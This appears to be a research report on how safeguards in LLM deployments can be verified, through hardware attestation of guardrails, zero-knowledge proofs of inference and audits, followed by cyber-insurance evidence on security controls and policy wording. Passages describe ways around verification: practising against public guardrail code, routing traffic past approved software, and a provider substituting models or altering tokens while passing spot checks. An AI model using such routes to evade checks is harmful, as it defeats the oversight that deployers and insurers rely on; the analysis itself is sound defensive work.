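In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built such a system for agents with a guardrail, their term for a filter on an agent's replies and actions. The guardrail's code is public and the processor measures it, but the developer's prompt stays secret. They altered the guardrail's code ten times and the signed statement and the reply 100 times each, and verification detected every alteration.

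Replies and guardrail checks took 25 to 38 per cent longer than on an ordinary server, and each signed statement took another tenth of a second. The protected server cost 19 cents an hour, or about 140 dollars a month, while an ordinary server that could run the agent cost one cent an hour, or about 8 dollars a month. The difference is negligible for a retailer that could lose 40,000 dollars a month to bad refunds.

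The experiments used outside services to run the agent's model and the model behind one of the guardrails. The signed statement therefore showed that the program had sent the text to the guard model's address, but not which model processed it. A retailer that rents its model would have the same gap unless its provider also offered attestation.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies the technique to the model itself. The provider loads an encrypted model into the protected environment, and the auditor loads encrypted tests, so neither has to show its files to the other. The processor signs a statement linking the hashes of the model and the tests to the score, and the statement goes into a public log. When customers later use the model, the protected environment runs it only if its hash matches the audited model's.

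Their 2025 prototype was slow because it ran on ordinary processors instead of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run LLMs. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on a similar machine without protection and 12 cents on a GPU. Newer GPUs have built-in protection. On one of these, Cai and colleagues found that protection slowed a small Llama model by 15 per cent when it handled one request at a time, and by under 3 per cent when it handled 64 at once. The main obstacle to attestation is now getting providers to offer it, rather than its running cost.

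Attestation also moves trust to the hardware vendor or cloud company. Researchers have repeatedly found attacks on protected processors, though a verifier can refuse statements from versions with known weaknesses. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect that states could get around the security features in AI chips until research makes substantial progress. A retailer is a far weaker adversary than a state, so the present technology is probably good enough for an insurance policy.

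### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof can remove the need to trust the hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that binds it to one set of model weights. It then attaches a proof to a reply, showing that the model with those weights produced the text from the given prompt. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing about the weights.

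*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how this works. The prover writes the model's computation as a very large set of equations and convinces the verifier that it knows values that satisfy them all. Much of an LLM's computation is adding up products, and a method called sumcheck checks a claimed sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds. In each round the verifier issues a random challenge, and a cheating prover would almost certainly give an inconsistent answer. A sum of about a billion terms takes only 30 rounds to check, but the prover still has to work through all the terms.

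The overhead of proving inference has fallen quickly. In 2024, zkLLM took more than 13 minutes to produce a proof for 2,048 tokens on a model with 13 billion weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which could detect when a routing service substitutes a cheaper model or an attacker alters replies. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports its overhead, and *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a rival system released the same month.

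| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights, about 17 billion in use per token | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights |
| Proving speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens a second | About 44 tokens a second |
| Cost compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
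| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No |

Solberg puts the cost of a proof at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. If all of the retailer's million monthly calls were that long, proving them all would cost 64,000 dollars a month, more than the bad refunds in the earlier example. Proving a random 1 per cent, or 10,000 calls, would cost 640 dollars. If the provider had swapped the model on even one call in 1,000, that sample would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of missing every swapped call. For this to work, the assessor would have to choose the calls after the replies had gone out.

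Both systems produce proofs for an integer version of the model, but providers normally run models with floating-point numbers, which round slightly differently from one machine to another. Sable's integer version chooses the same most likely token as the original in 86.3 per cent of positions. For this plan to work, the provider would therefore have to serve the integer version to everyone, and Song objects that providers don't run such versions. Sable's versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard benchmarks, so some customers might accept them.

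Song instead proposes checking random pieces of the ordinary computation, including the hidden prompt and reasoning settings, within a tolerance for rounding. But at the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) also saves time by revealing only the values along a path through the network. It commits to a whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a computation on a model with 7 billion weights.

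What a proof covers matters as much as its cost. According to Solberg, FlashProve checks only one token by default, and a reply that someone has cut short passes as complete. Anthropic does not promise that FlashProve's paper, its formally verified protocol and its working code all match. For a refund assistant, it is best to wait a year or two before asking about proofs.

### Poor software and missing traffic

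A bad filter passes all of these checks as easily as a good one. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails that Jin and colleagues attested, caught 54 per cent of unsafe content, and 41 per cent of what it flagged was safe. The guardrail's code has to be public, so a dishonest developer can also practise getting around it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising their system as proof of safety. How much the approved value indicates about safety depends on the tests that the software passed before someone approved it.

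Traffic can also bypass the approved software. If the retailer runs the attested program on the web chat and an older one on the phone app, the app's customers will have no protection even though every signed statement is genuine. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate problem for arms-control-style agreements, where inspectors must check the declared uses of AI chips and also rule out undeclared ones. They propose network taps and power meters, among other measures, which would be far out of proportion for a retailer.

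The retailer's assessor can instead compare the number of refunds with the number of signed statements. If the payment company recorded 10,000 refunds from the assistant and only 9,500 have a signed statement, 500 went around the approved software. The retailer can prevent this by having the payment login released only to a program with the approved measurement. An unapproved program could still promise a refund, as Air Canada's chatbot did. To find such a program, the assessor can plant test conversations on every route and ask for the signed statement behind each reply.

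## Whether cyber insurers' security requirements reduced losses

Checking a safeguard costs money, so an insurer that requires a check will want to know whether it leads to fewer or smaller claims. LLM deployments have too short a loss history to show this, but cyber insurance offers a precedent. Cyber policies cover losses such as the cost of restoring data, revenue lost while systems are down, and claims by people whose data leaked. From 2019, ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, became so frequent and expensive that insurers raised prices and began requiring specific security controls. One of the best known is multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone.

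Whether this worked depends on the answers to three questions:

- Do companies with a control make fewer claims?
- Do insurers' requirements make companies adopt the control?
- Does adoption under that pressure reduce losses?

The evidence on whether insurers' security requirements reduce losses is indirect. Studies that match companies' controls with their claims provide evidence only on whether the controls work, and surveys of insurance buyers provide some evidence about adoption. A direct test would compare companies whose insurer imposed a requirement with similar companies whose insurer did not, but nobody seems to have published one.

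### How insurers learned about controls

Insurers have mostly relied on application forms. Woods, Agrafiotis and colleagues (2017), in *Mapping the coverage of security controls in cyber insurance proposal forms*, compared 24 British and American forms, written between 2008 and 2016, with two standard lists of security practices. Twenty-three forms had questions about malware protection, 19 about backups and 18 about encryption. None had questions about an inventory of the company's devices and software, or about how it limits administrator accounts. The Center for Internet Security, which publishes one of the two lists, puts these missing practices among its top five priorities.

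In many questions, insurers asked only whether a control existed, for example whether the company was "conducting regular penetration tests", in which specialists try to break into its systems. A company that buys the cheapest test once a year can truthfully answer yes.

Insurers often followed up by interviewing senior IT staff or visiting the company, which may have covered some of what the forms left out. But interviews and visits take time, and Woods and colleagues expected insurers to rely more on the forms as smaller companies started to buy cover.

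The other main source is an outside scan, which doesn't need the company's help. Software examines the company's network from the internet, as an attacker would, and records which services it can reach, what software they run and any signs of infection. Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, describe choosing between the two sources as choosing between good data about part of the network and poor data about all of it.

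| What an insurer might want to know | Application form | Outside scan |
|---|---|---|
| Is a remote-login service open to the internet? | Only if the applicant knows | Usually |
| Does a web or mail server run outdated software? | Only if the applicant knows | Often, unless the server hides its version |
| Is there a server that everyone has forgotten? | No | Often |
| Does every account need MFA? | Claimed | No |
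| Does security software run on every laptop? | Claimed | No |
| Does anyone watch the alerts? | Claimed | No |
| Do the backups work? | Claimed | No |

Scans can often find the remote-access systems where many attacks begin, but they can't detect whether some employees are exempt from multi-factor authentication (MFA) when they use those systems. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) reports that 45 per cent of one insurer's ransomware claims in 2024 began with access through a virtual private network (VPN), which lets staff connect to the company's network from elsewhere. Another 18 per cent began with remote desktop software. The report was written for the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurance companies.

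Even so, insurers seem to have trusted applicants' own answers more than outside security scans. Pain and Romanosky include a summary of a study by Dingchen Ning, of the University of St. Gallen, that used an American broker's data. Among companies seeking cover in 2021 and 2022, a score based on their own answers helped predict which ones obtained it, while a security score from an outside vendor did not. Such outside scores have been useful for predicting incidents, but insurers may have had good reasons to be cautious, because mostly large insurers had access to the scores and vendors sometimes adjusted them after an incident.

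*Cyber rates are falling but insurers are asking harder questions* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that underwriters are moving beyond questionnaires and demanding documents that show a company has improved its controls.

### Do companies with a control claim less?

Marsh McLennan, a large insurance broker and consultancy, holds both its clients' security questionnaires and their claims. Its *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023) matched the questionnaire answers with American claims from November 2020 to November 2021. It also counted incidents that clients reported to their insurer but caused no insured loss. For each control, it divided the rate of claims among companies that answered no by the rate among those that answered yes. A ratio of 2 means that companies without the control claimed twice as often.

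| Control | Ratio | Companies answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening: software enforces safe settings and restores them | 5.58 | 96% |
| Privileged access: software manages administrator rights on each computer | 2.92 | 35% |
| Advanced security software on computers | 2.23 | 82% |
| Fixing high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Fixing critical flaws within seven days | 1.57 | 53% |

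MFA scored 1.44, which corresponds to about 31 per cent fewer claims, but only for companies that answered yes to all three questions about it. Hardening corresponds to 82 per cent fewer. Control of administrator rights, which came second, was one of the subjects missing from the 24 older forms. The hardening question covers whether settings stay in place as well as whether they were applied, because the software restores any setting that somebody changes.

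The ranking is less certain than a figure as precise as 5.58 implies, because 96 per cent of companies had hardening and the figure depends on the few that did not. Suppose the sample contained 1,000 companies, so that 40 lacked hardening, and 5 per cent of the others made a claim. The ratio would then fall from about 5.5 to 4 if eight of the 40 made a claim instead of 11. Companies without hardening were probably also badly run in other ways, since nearly every other company had it.

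Marsh McLennan tested each control without adjusting for the others, and acknowledges that the controls tend to occur together. The result for one control may therefore partly reflect others. For example, fixing high-severity flaws quickly had a stronger association with claims than fixing critical flaws quickly, even though critical flaws are worse. A likely explanation is that only unusually careful companies fix the less urgent flaws within a week, and the stronger association reflects their general care.

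Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) found that companies that regularly rehearse their response to a breach were 13 per cent less likely to have a serious incident. Rehearsals mainly help after a breach has happened, so the lower rate may partly reflect how well these companies are run. Marsh McLennan suggests that planning encourages better habits and stronger controls.

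The 2025 results are more informative than yes-or-no answers because they include how fully companies had deployed a control. Endpoint detection is software that spots and responds to attacks on a computer. Each additional 25 percentage points of laptops and workstations with it was associated with a further 10 per cent reduction in the likelihood of a breach. If those reductions multiply, companies with endpoint detection on all their machines would be about 19 per cent less likely to have a breach than companies with it on half (1 − 0.9²). Both groups would answer "yes" if asked only whether they have endpoint detection.

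Woods and Seymour reviewed 18 studies, 11 from industry and seven from universities, that linked controls with incidents or losses at real organisations. The studies repeatedly found fewer incidents at organisations that exposed less to the internet and at those that installed security fixes quickly. In one insurer's data, companies using software that its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to claim. In another insurer's data, 0.07 per cent of companies that used Google's email service made a claim, compared with 0.19 per cent of those that ran Microsoft's email software on their own servers.

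Woods and Seymour conclude that how a company implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has one, and that rules requiring specific controls are therefore unlikely to reduce risk. The evidence supports the first claim better than the second. A rule can also specify how to implement a control, for example by setting a deadline for fixing flaws, although they point out that such deadlines can waste effort on flaws that nobody exploits.

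Pain and Romanosky list Woods and Seymour, who wrote the review, as staff of Coalition, an insurer that scans its customers' networks and whose claims data the review uses. This calls for some caution, because the review ranks what scans can detect so highly. Woods and Seymour do warn that researchers have mostly studied whatever was easy to measure from outside. They also note that few of the studies could separate cause from correlation. Banks, for instance, suffer many attacks despite strong controls, because criminals target them.

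### Why MFA protects accounts better than companies

Woods and Seymour describe a puzzle: multi-factor authentication (MFA) protected accounts well in two studies, but had the weakest association with claims of the 11 controls in Marsh McLennan's 2023 comparison. A study of Microsoft accounts found that MFA reduced the risk of compromise by 99 per cent. A Google study found that asking for confirmation on the user's own device stopped 94 per cent of phishing attacks and 76 per cent of targeted ones.

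Part of the answer may be incomplete coverage. Take an invented company with 200 accounts, 196 of which have MFA. The other four belong to a retired director, two contractors and an old printer system. Suppose each account without MFA has a 10 per cent chance of compromise per year, independently of the others. The chance that an attacker gets into at least one of the four is

1 − (1 − 0.10)^4 ≈ 34%

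The company has MFA on 98 per cent of its accounts but still has a 34 per cent chance each year of a break-in through the other 2 per cent. The manager who fills out the insurance form may well answer yes when asked whether the company uses MFA.

The other 196 accounts are not perfectly safe either. If MFA lowers the risk for each of them by 99 per cent, from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the company's total risk under three arrangements is:

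| Accounts with MFA | Expected break-ins per year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None of 200 | 20 | Almost 100% |
| 196 of 200 | 0.6 | 46% |
| All 200 | 0.2 | 18% |

Protecting 196 of a company's 200 accounts prevents 97 per cent of the expected break-ins but only about halves the chance of having at least one. If one break-in is enough to cause a claim, a control that works 99 per cent of the time on each account can look mediocre in claims data. Protecting the last four accounts reduces the company's risk of at least one break-in from 46 to 18 per cent. The real benefit of protecting those four could be larger, because attackers look for unprotected accounts instead of choosing at random.

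This arithmetic can't explain everything. Criminals also get in through software flaws, which MFA doesn't address. Woods and Seymour suggest that Marsh McLennan's clients may be large companies that face more skilled attackers, who can sometimes get around MFA. The kind of MFA also matters. In Marsh McLennan's 2025 analysis, phishing-resistant MFA was associated with a 9 per cent lower likelihood of a breach than other MFA.

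The results for individual MFA questions in 2023 were odd. Requiring MFA for all remote logins scored 1.25, but requiring it for all administrator accounts scored 0.85, meaning that companies with that protection claimed slightly more often. Marsh McLennan interprets this as a sign that partial MFA has no discernible effect. Another possible explanation is that companies that had more to lose, or had recently been attacked, were more likely to require MFA for administrator accounts.

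Other evidence also suggests that MFA is partly a marker for well-run companies. In a ransomware study covered by Woods and Seymour, 69 per cent of victims with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81 per cent of those without it. MFA does not restore locked files, so the difference probably comes from other precautions the companies with MFA had taken.

### An attempt to isolate the effect in Israel

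Companies often buy security after an attack, which can make security look harmful. Gandal, Moore and colleagues found this pattern in a compulsory government survey from 2020 and 2021, which they analyzed in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*. The six basic precautions studied included two-factor authentication, strong passwords and up-to-date software. Companies with all six were about 10 percentage points more likely to have had an incident in the past year, even after allowing for size, industry and internet use.

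To get around the problem of timing, Gandal and colleagues used a 2017 government security directive. Their sample was the 993 companies that knew about the directive, 384 of which had fully implemented it. They assumed that these 384 were more alert to the danger and had mostly adopted their precautions before the year covered by the survey. They then estimated the effect of precautions using only the variation associated with implementing the directive, a technique known as instrumental variables.

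This reversed the result, and the six precautions now reduced the chance of an incident by 38 percentage points. The chance fell from 80 to 42 per cent for the companies most at risk, which were large, had high revenue, sold online and used cloud services.

The estimated 38-point reduction has a standard error of 22 percentage points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 81 points to an increase of about 5. The model also subtracts 38 points from every company's chance of an incident. A small company with none of the risk factors starts at 26 per cent, so its predicted chance would be negative, which means the estimate can't apply to every company. "Incident" includes failed attacks that the company had to handle, and only about a tenth of the companies with an incident reported any harm, so incidents are very different from insurance claims.

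The method also requires that alertness reduces incidents only by leading companies to adopt more precautions. This is doubtful, because an alert company probably runs its precautions better too. Among companies with all six precautions, 47 per cent of those that had fully implemented the directive had an incident, compared with 65 per cent of those that had not. Gandal and colleagues attribute the difference to timing, but better upkeep would explain it equally well. In either case, both groups would have given an insurer the same answers about which of the six precautions they had.

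Gandal and colleagues expect the true effect to be larger than their estimate, because some companies may have implemented the directive in response to an attack. Their work and the claims studies together make it likely that security controls prevent incidents, but how much each control prevents is still unclear.

### Do insurers' demands change what companies do?

Several surveys suggest that insurers' requirements lead companies to improve their security. Pain and Romanosky cite a Delinea survey in which about 96 per cent of companies had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved their cover, and a Sophos survey in which 76 per cent had invested in their defences to apply for cover. FIR Risk Advisory's *E72* (2025) summarises a Berkeley study in which 80 per cent of healthcare respondents had added controls, staff or audits to qualify.

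Delinea and Sophos sell security products, so they benefit when companies believe that insurance requires such products. The surveys also rely on companies' own accounts of their motives, and the 96 per cent may include companies that would have bought the product anyway. A company may also have bought a product without installing it on every machine.

Refusals of cover are more concrete evidence of pressure. In Pain and Romanosky's report, a contributor from the insurer Allianz describes an airport that could not get cover, partly because it lacked MFA for remote access. By 2023, Marsh McLennan was calling certain controls a minimum requirement for cover. A company that needs insurance to win a contract has a strong reason to meet such a requirement.

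Price provides a weaker incentive. In Ning's study, companies' outside security scores made no meaningful difference to their premiums, and insurers limited their exposure mainly by capping cover. Discounts may also change little. In Pain and Romanosky's example, a company won't spend 100,000 dollars on security to save 10,000 dollars on a policy that pays out at most 100,000.

Attacks can also lead companies to improve their security without any demand from an insurer. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) compared 102 American organisations that suffered ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with 102 similar ones that had not reported an attack. Between 2018 and 2022, the average number of core security product types they used, out of four, rose from 1.31 to 1.91 among the victims and hardly changed among the others, from 1.41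 to 1.37. The study did not track insurance, so some victims may have been responding to their insurer at renewal. Still, a rise in adoption after 2020 does not by itself show that insurers caused it.

The *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026), a submission to the US Treasury by the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), goes further, arguing that cyber insurance is not improving security behaviour. It concedes that security chiefs use underwriting questions to win arguments with their boards. But it finds that underwriting still relies on companies' own statements, and that insurers have not used claims to hold companies to what they promised. FDD wants the government to share insurers' largest losses, which is easier to justify if the market is failing. Pain and Romanosky were writing for an association of insurers, which has the opposite interest. Even so, they accept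 that insurers struggle to tell safer companies from riskier ones, and that insurers' terms do not always give weak companies a strong incentive to improve.

Insurance could even make companies less careful. In *Ahead of the Breach*, a research poster on publicly traded companies, Oyima-Antseleve concludes that cyber insurance replaces investment in security instead of adding to it. The poster's evidence for this is only indirect, because none of its regressions measures security spending. It shows that insured companies held more cash as their risk of a breach rose, and that their odds of a breach were about 2.6 times those of uninsured companies. But companies that expect a breach may be more likely to buy insurance, and the poster finds signs of this.

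Given the refusals and surveys, the requirements probably led some companies to adopt controls, at least in the form described on insurance applications. There is much less reason to believe that insurers influenced how well those companies ran the controls. *Insurance and enterprise*, a study based on interviews with industry insiders, found that insurers had largely left security decisions to their customers but had become good at limiting damage and restoring systems after an attack.

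### Loss ratios and claims since 2020

Insurers' results give mixed evidence on whether the requirements worked. The usual measure is the loss ratio, the share of premiums that goes to claims. In the American market, it rose above 50 per cent during the pandemic's ransomware surge and fell after insurers tightened their terms. It rose again in 2024 and 2025, reaching 53 per cent, according to Claims Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026).

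The loss ratio is poor evidence about security because it depends on prices. Suppose 1,000 companies each pay 10,000 dollars for cover and make claims of 7 million dollars in total. The insurer then raises its price by 60 per cent, and the claims stay the same:

Before: 7 million / 10 million = 70%

After: 7 million / 16 million ≈ 44%

The ratio has improved greatly, but higher prices could have caused that even if the security requirements prevented no attacks. An analyst at the rating agency AM Best told Reinsurance News that prices rose after the surge. The latest increase in the ratio came while prices were falling, so it does not prove that controls have stopped working.

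Claim frequency, the number of claims per insured company per year, is a better measure because it doesn't depend directly on price. The nearest public figures count policies, not companies. Hinton (2026), in *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows*, gives figures from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents American state regulators. Domestic insurers reported 56,323 claims in 2025, 20 per cent more than the year before. The number of policies grew faster, by 33 per cent to 5.84 million:

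2025: 56,323 / 5,840,000 ≈ 0.96 claims per 100 policies

Change from 2024: 1.20 / 1.33 ≈ 0.90

Claims per policy fell by about 10 per cent in a year when the number of claims rose by a fifth, but this may not mean that anyone became safer. NAIC's *2025 Cybersecurity Insurance Report* (2025) explains that insurers' filings cover both full cyber policies and endorsements, which add some cyber cover to another kind of policy. If most of the new policies are small endorsements for small businesses, claims per policy will fall because those customers rarely claim.

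Geller (2026) reports that large businesses' cyber insurance claims have become less frequent but more expensive. In data from the insurer Chubb, the average claim from large businesses nearly doubled, partly because of business interruption and privacy lawsuits (Insurance Journal, *Chubb*, 2026). Better security could have produced this pattern by stopping minor attacks but not serious ones. Higher deductibles, the part of a loss that the customer pays, could also have produced it, because small losses would then never become claims.

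Narrower cover can reduce insurers' losses in other ways too. A lower payout limit reduces what the insurer pays after a large attack without reducing the victim's losses. If an insurer refuses to cover the airport without MFA, the insurer's claims may fall, but the airport remains as exposed as before unless the refusal persuades it to adopt MFA. FDD adds that some customers have responded to higher costs and narrower cover by going without insurance. Insurers' figures then no longer include those customers' losses.

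Attacks have also changed. Extortionists increasingly steal data and threaten to publish it without locking any files, according to Insurance Journal's *Cyber Ransom Attacks Up, but Payments Headed Down on Better Preparedness* (2026). These attacks need fewer tools, so smaller and less skilled groups can carry them out. Good backups help a company recover locked files, but they don't stop attackers from publishing stolen ones. A control that reduced losses in 2021 might therefore prevent less loss in 2026, even if the company ran it equally well.

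Insurers see only a small part of total cyber losses. FDD compares American claims of about $3 billion in 2023 with a White House estimate that malicious cyber activity cost the economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016. The costs of cyber incidents in general have risen. In one estimate in Pain and Romanosky's report, the median loss rose from $190,000 to nearly $3 million over 15 years. Losses might have risen faster without insurers' requirements, but these figures can't show whether they would have.

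### The closest thing to a causal study

Marsh's *MythBusters* (2026), a study with the University of St. Gallen, comes closer to answering the question than any of these figures. It used more than a decade of data on Marsh clients with revenue below $1 billion. It compared clients that bought cyber insurance during that time with similar companies that never did, before and after the year of purchase, and adjusted for size, industry and location. The two groups had similar rates of ransomware attacks before the purchase, and the study found no evidence that the buyers' risk rose afterwards. The university's notice about the study describes it as the first its authors know of on whether cyber insurance affects the likelihood of an attack.

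Marsh, which sells insurance, presents the result as reassurance that buying it does not make a company a target. But the comparison is also relevant to security requirements, because if insurers had forced customers to adopt controls that prevented many attacks, buyers' risk should have fallen compared with that of other companies. The study reports no such fall, and according to its full title, buying insurance "Doesn't Change Your Risk of an Attack".

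That is weak evidence against a large benefit, and far from proof that there was none. The study tested the effect of buying insurance, not of any particular requirement, and many companies may have bought it before insurers became strict. It measured how often ransomware attacks happened, not how much they cost, so it would not show whether required backups made recovery cheaper. Two effects could also have cancelled out, if the required controls prevented some attacks while being insured made companies careless about others. Ning's study found no sign of such carelessness, which makes this less likely. To separate the effects, researchers would need to know which controls each insurer demanded, when it began demanding them, and whether the company had put them in place.

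## Writing a safeguard into a policy or a certificate

Cyber insurers agreed on many of the controls they wanted, but insurers are still deciding whether to cover LLM deployments at all. Those that do must describe a safeguard in words that a court or an auditor can apply.

### The market for AI cover in late 2026

Most companies that use an LLM have no insurance policy written for it. They rely on general liability, cyber and professional policies, and many insurers have been excluding AI from these. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced generative AI exclusions that insurers can add to general liability policies. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports 2,369 records of such exclusions in force across 49 states by the middle of the year. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from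 AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a news report that state regulators had approved over 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages.

*The coverage gap*, by aicentral, reports that the insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to bar claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including claims over products that merely incorporate it. Read literally, that wording could exclude a claim over a letter that an employee wrote and an LLM proofread. AIG also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI but said it had no immediate plans to do so. A count of filings therefore overstates how much cover companies have lost.

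Other policies don't mention AI. Phillips warns that this leaves cover open to interpretation, and Rosanes (2026) reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that disputes over AI agents may already be forming. Suppose the fictional retailer's cyber policy pays for "unauthorised transfers of funds". The refund assistant had authority to pay up to 200 dollars but paid the wrong people. The retailer could reasonably argue that those refunds were unauthorised, and the insurer could reasonably argue that they weren't.

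Dedicated products are growing from a small base. The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy in September 2026, the latest step in a rollout announced in June (Recamara, 2026, *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy*). Erin Kenneally, a researcher on AI insurance whom Hinton interviewed, says specialist products are usually narrow, with low limits. Some add a layer of AI liability to a cyber policy, while others pay when an AI system's measured performance falls short. She finds that they mostly suit frequent, limited losses, which would include bad refunds but not a single failure that hits thousands of companies at once.

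Insurers may still ask applicants only general questions, such as Philadelphia Indemnity's question about the share of revenue that comes from AI. An underwriter who reads "30 per cent" learns nothing about any of the five safeguards. The detailed questions on a cyber form don't help either, because they concern passwords, software updates and backups.

### Do cyber controls help against AI incidents?

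Kenneally has put a number on that gap. She told Hinton that in about 92 per cent of AI incidents, no standard cyber control would have helped. She collected 357 publicly reported incidents from roughly April 2025 to March 2026, using sources such as the AI Incident Database. For each one, she judged whether a standard control in place before the incident would plausibly have interrupted the harm or materially reduced it:

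| Her judgement | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No standard control applied | 329 | 92% |
| A control would have helped partly | 28 | 8% |
| Standard controls would have prevented it fully | 0 | 0% |

The arithmetic is right, but the figure depends on Kenneally's judgements alone, and she runs a company, DLTASKOP, that aims to sell underwriters the evidence they need to price AI risk. Having a second person code the same incidents separately would have shown how much the result depends on her. The result would probably hold despite some disagreement. If someone else moved a tenth of the 329 incidents into the second row, the share would still be 83 per cent.

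The choice of incidents matters more, because a public database collects what journalists and volunteers notice. It therefore contains many strange or alarming cases and few of the routine ones that fill an insurer's claims files. A break-in at a company that happens to use AI may count as a cyber incident and never enter the database. Some entries would not be insured losses for a deployer. The 92 per cent is a share of reported AI incidents, not of claims or of money lost.

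The explanation for the figure is still convincing. MFA checks who is logging in, and a software update closes a known security hole, but neither can show that a decision the system was allowed to make was a good one. The risk-modelling firm CyberCube also points out that AI can cause harm without an attacker, while working exactly as designed. MFA on every Air Canada account would not have corrected its chatbot's answer about bereavement fares.

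Kenneally tested only cyber controls, so her figure is not evidence that the five LLM safeguards would have helped in those 329 cases. An AI insurer needs to ask different questions from a cyber insurer, but her figure can't be used to rank them.

### Four ways to write a requirement

Once an underwriter has chosen a safeguard, the legal form of the requirement determines what happens if the safeguard turns out to be missing. The rules differ between countries and between American states, but insurers broadly use four forms:

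| Form | Example for the refund assistant | Usual result if it proves false |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on the application | "We filter the assistant's replies on every route" | The insurer can rescind the policy if the answer mattered to its decision |
| Warranty | "The filter will stay in blocking mode throughout the policy" | Cover ends or pauses, depending on the law |
| Condition | "The company must keep logs for 12 months and hand them over after a loss" | The insurer can refuse a claim that the breach affects |
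| Premium credit | "100,000 dollars off if the filter covers every route" | The insurer can withdraw the credit, and may rescind if a false answer earned it |

Rescission treats the policy as if it had never existed. The insurer returns the premium and pays nothing, even for earlier claims. In many places it must show that a true answer would have led it to refuse the policy or charge more. Some states also let it rescind for an honest mistake.

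A statement on the application describes the situation on the day it is signed, whereas a warranty can be a promise about the whole policy period. English law used to end cover permanently once a company broke a warranty, even if the breach had nothing to do with the loss. The Insurance Act 2015 instead suspends cover until the company fixes the breach. If a retailer's filter was off in March and back on in April, a loss in May would normally be covered.

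The Act also softened the penalty for a careless wrong answer by a business. If the insurer would have charged more for a true answer, it can reduce the claim in proportion. Suppose the full premium is 500,000 dollars and the retailer paid 400,000 after a credit it had not earned:

400,000 / 500,000 = 80%

The insurer would pay 800,000 dollars of a 1 million dollar claim. If the false answer was deliberate or reckless, the insurer could treat the whole policy as void and keep the premium.

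A warranty about an LLM safeguard should cover something the retailer fully controls, such as the 200-dollar limit or the filter's blocking mode, rather than a result. Suppose the retailer warranted that its assistant would never pay a refund against policy. At a failure rate of one in a thousand conversations, it would break the warranty about 200 times a month. The insurance policy would be nearly worthless, because the event that caused a claim would itself breach the warranty.

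Vague wording, by contrast, can make a misleading answer defensible. Courts generally read unclear insurance wording against the insurer that wrote it, so a retailer with a filter on only one of three routes could defend answering "yes" to "Do you filter outputs?" A better question specifies the date, the routes, the filter's version, its threshold and whether it blocks or only records, so that the answer is either true or false on that date. An insurer that wants evidence of effect can ask for a test result, such as the share of 300 labelled bad replies that the filter stopped.

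### Two disputes over false answers

In *Travelers v. International Control Services* (2022), the insurer asked a federal court in Illinois to rescind an electronics manufacturer's cyber policy. The manufacturer had stated in its application, including a signed form about multifactor authentication (MFA), that it required MFA for administrators and for remote access. In May 2022, soon after the policy began, the company suffered a ransomware attack. After investigating, Travelers alleged that MFA protected the firewall but not the company's server. In August the two sides agreed to treat the policy as void from the start, so no judge ruled on whether the answers were false.

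The company did have MFA, so it would have passed a check for presence, but according to Travelers it would have failed one for coverage. A filter installed only on an English web chat leaves the same kind of gap. As is typical with self-reports, Travelers discovered the problem only when it had a reason to look, and by then the manufacturer had suffered the attack and lost its cover as well.

*Columbia Casualty v. Cottage Health* (2015) concerned security controls that a policyholder allegedly failed to maintain. Cottage Health, a group of California hospitals, had left about 32,500 patients' records reachable from the internet in 2013. Its insurer, Columbia, funded a $4.125 million settlement with the patients, then sued to recover the money. Cottage Health had said that it checked for security updates at least weekly, installed them within 30 days and replaced factory settings. Columbia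 alleged that these answers were untrue. It also relied on an exclusion for any failure to "continuously implement" the controls named in the insurance application.

That exclusion turned every answer on the form into a promise for the whole policy period. Under similar wording, the fictional retailer would have broken that promise when its developer switched the filter from blocking to recording, even though the answer was true when the form was signed three weeks earlier. This gives the insurer strong protection and the retailer very little, because a system with five changing parts will almost certainly stop matching its description at some point in a year.

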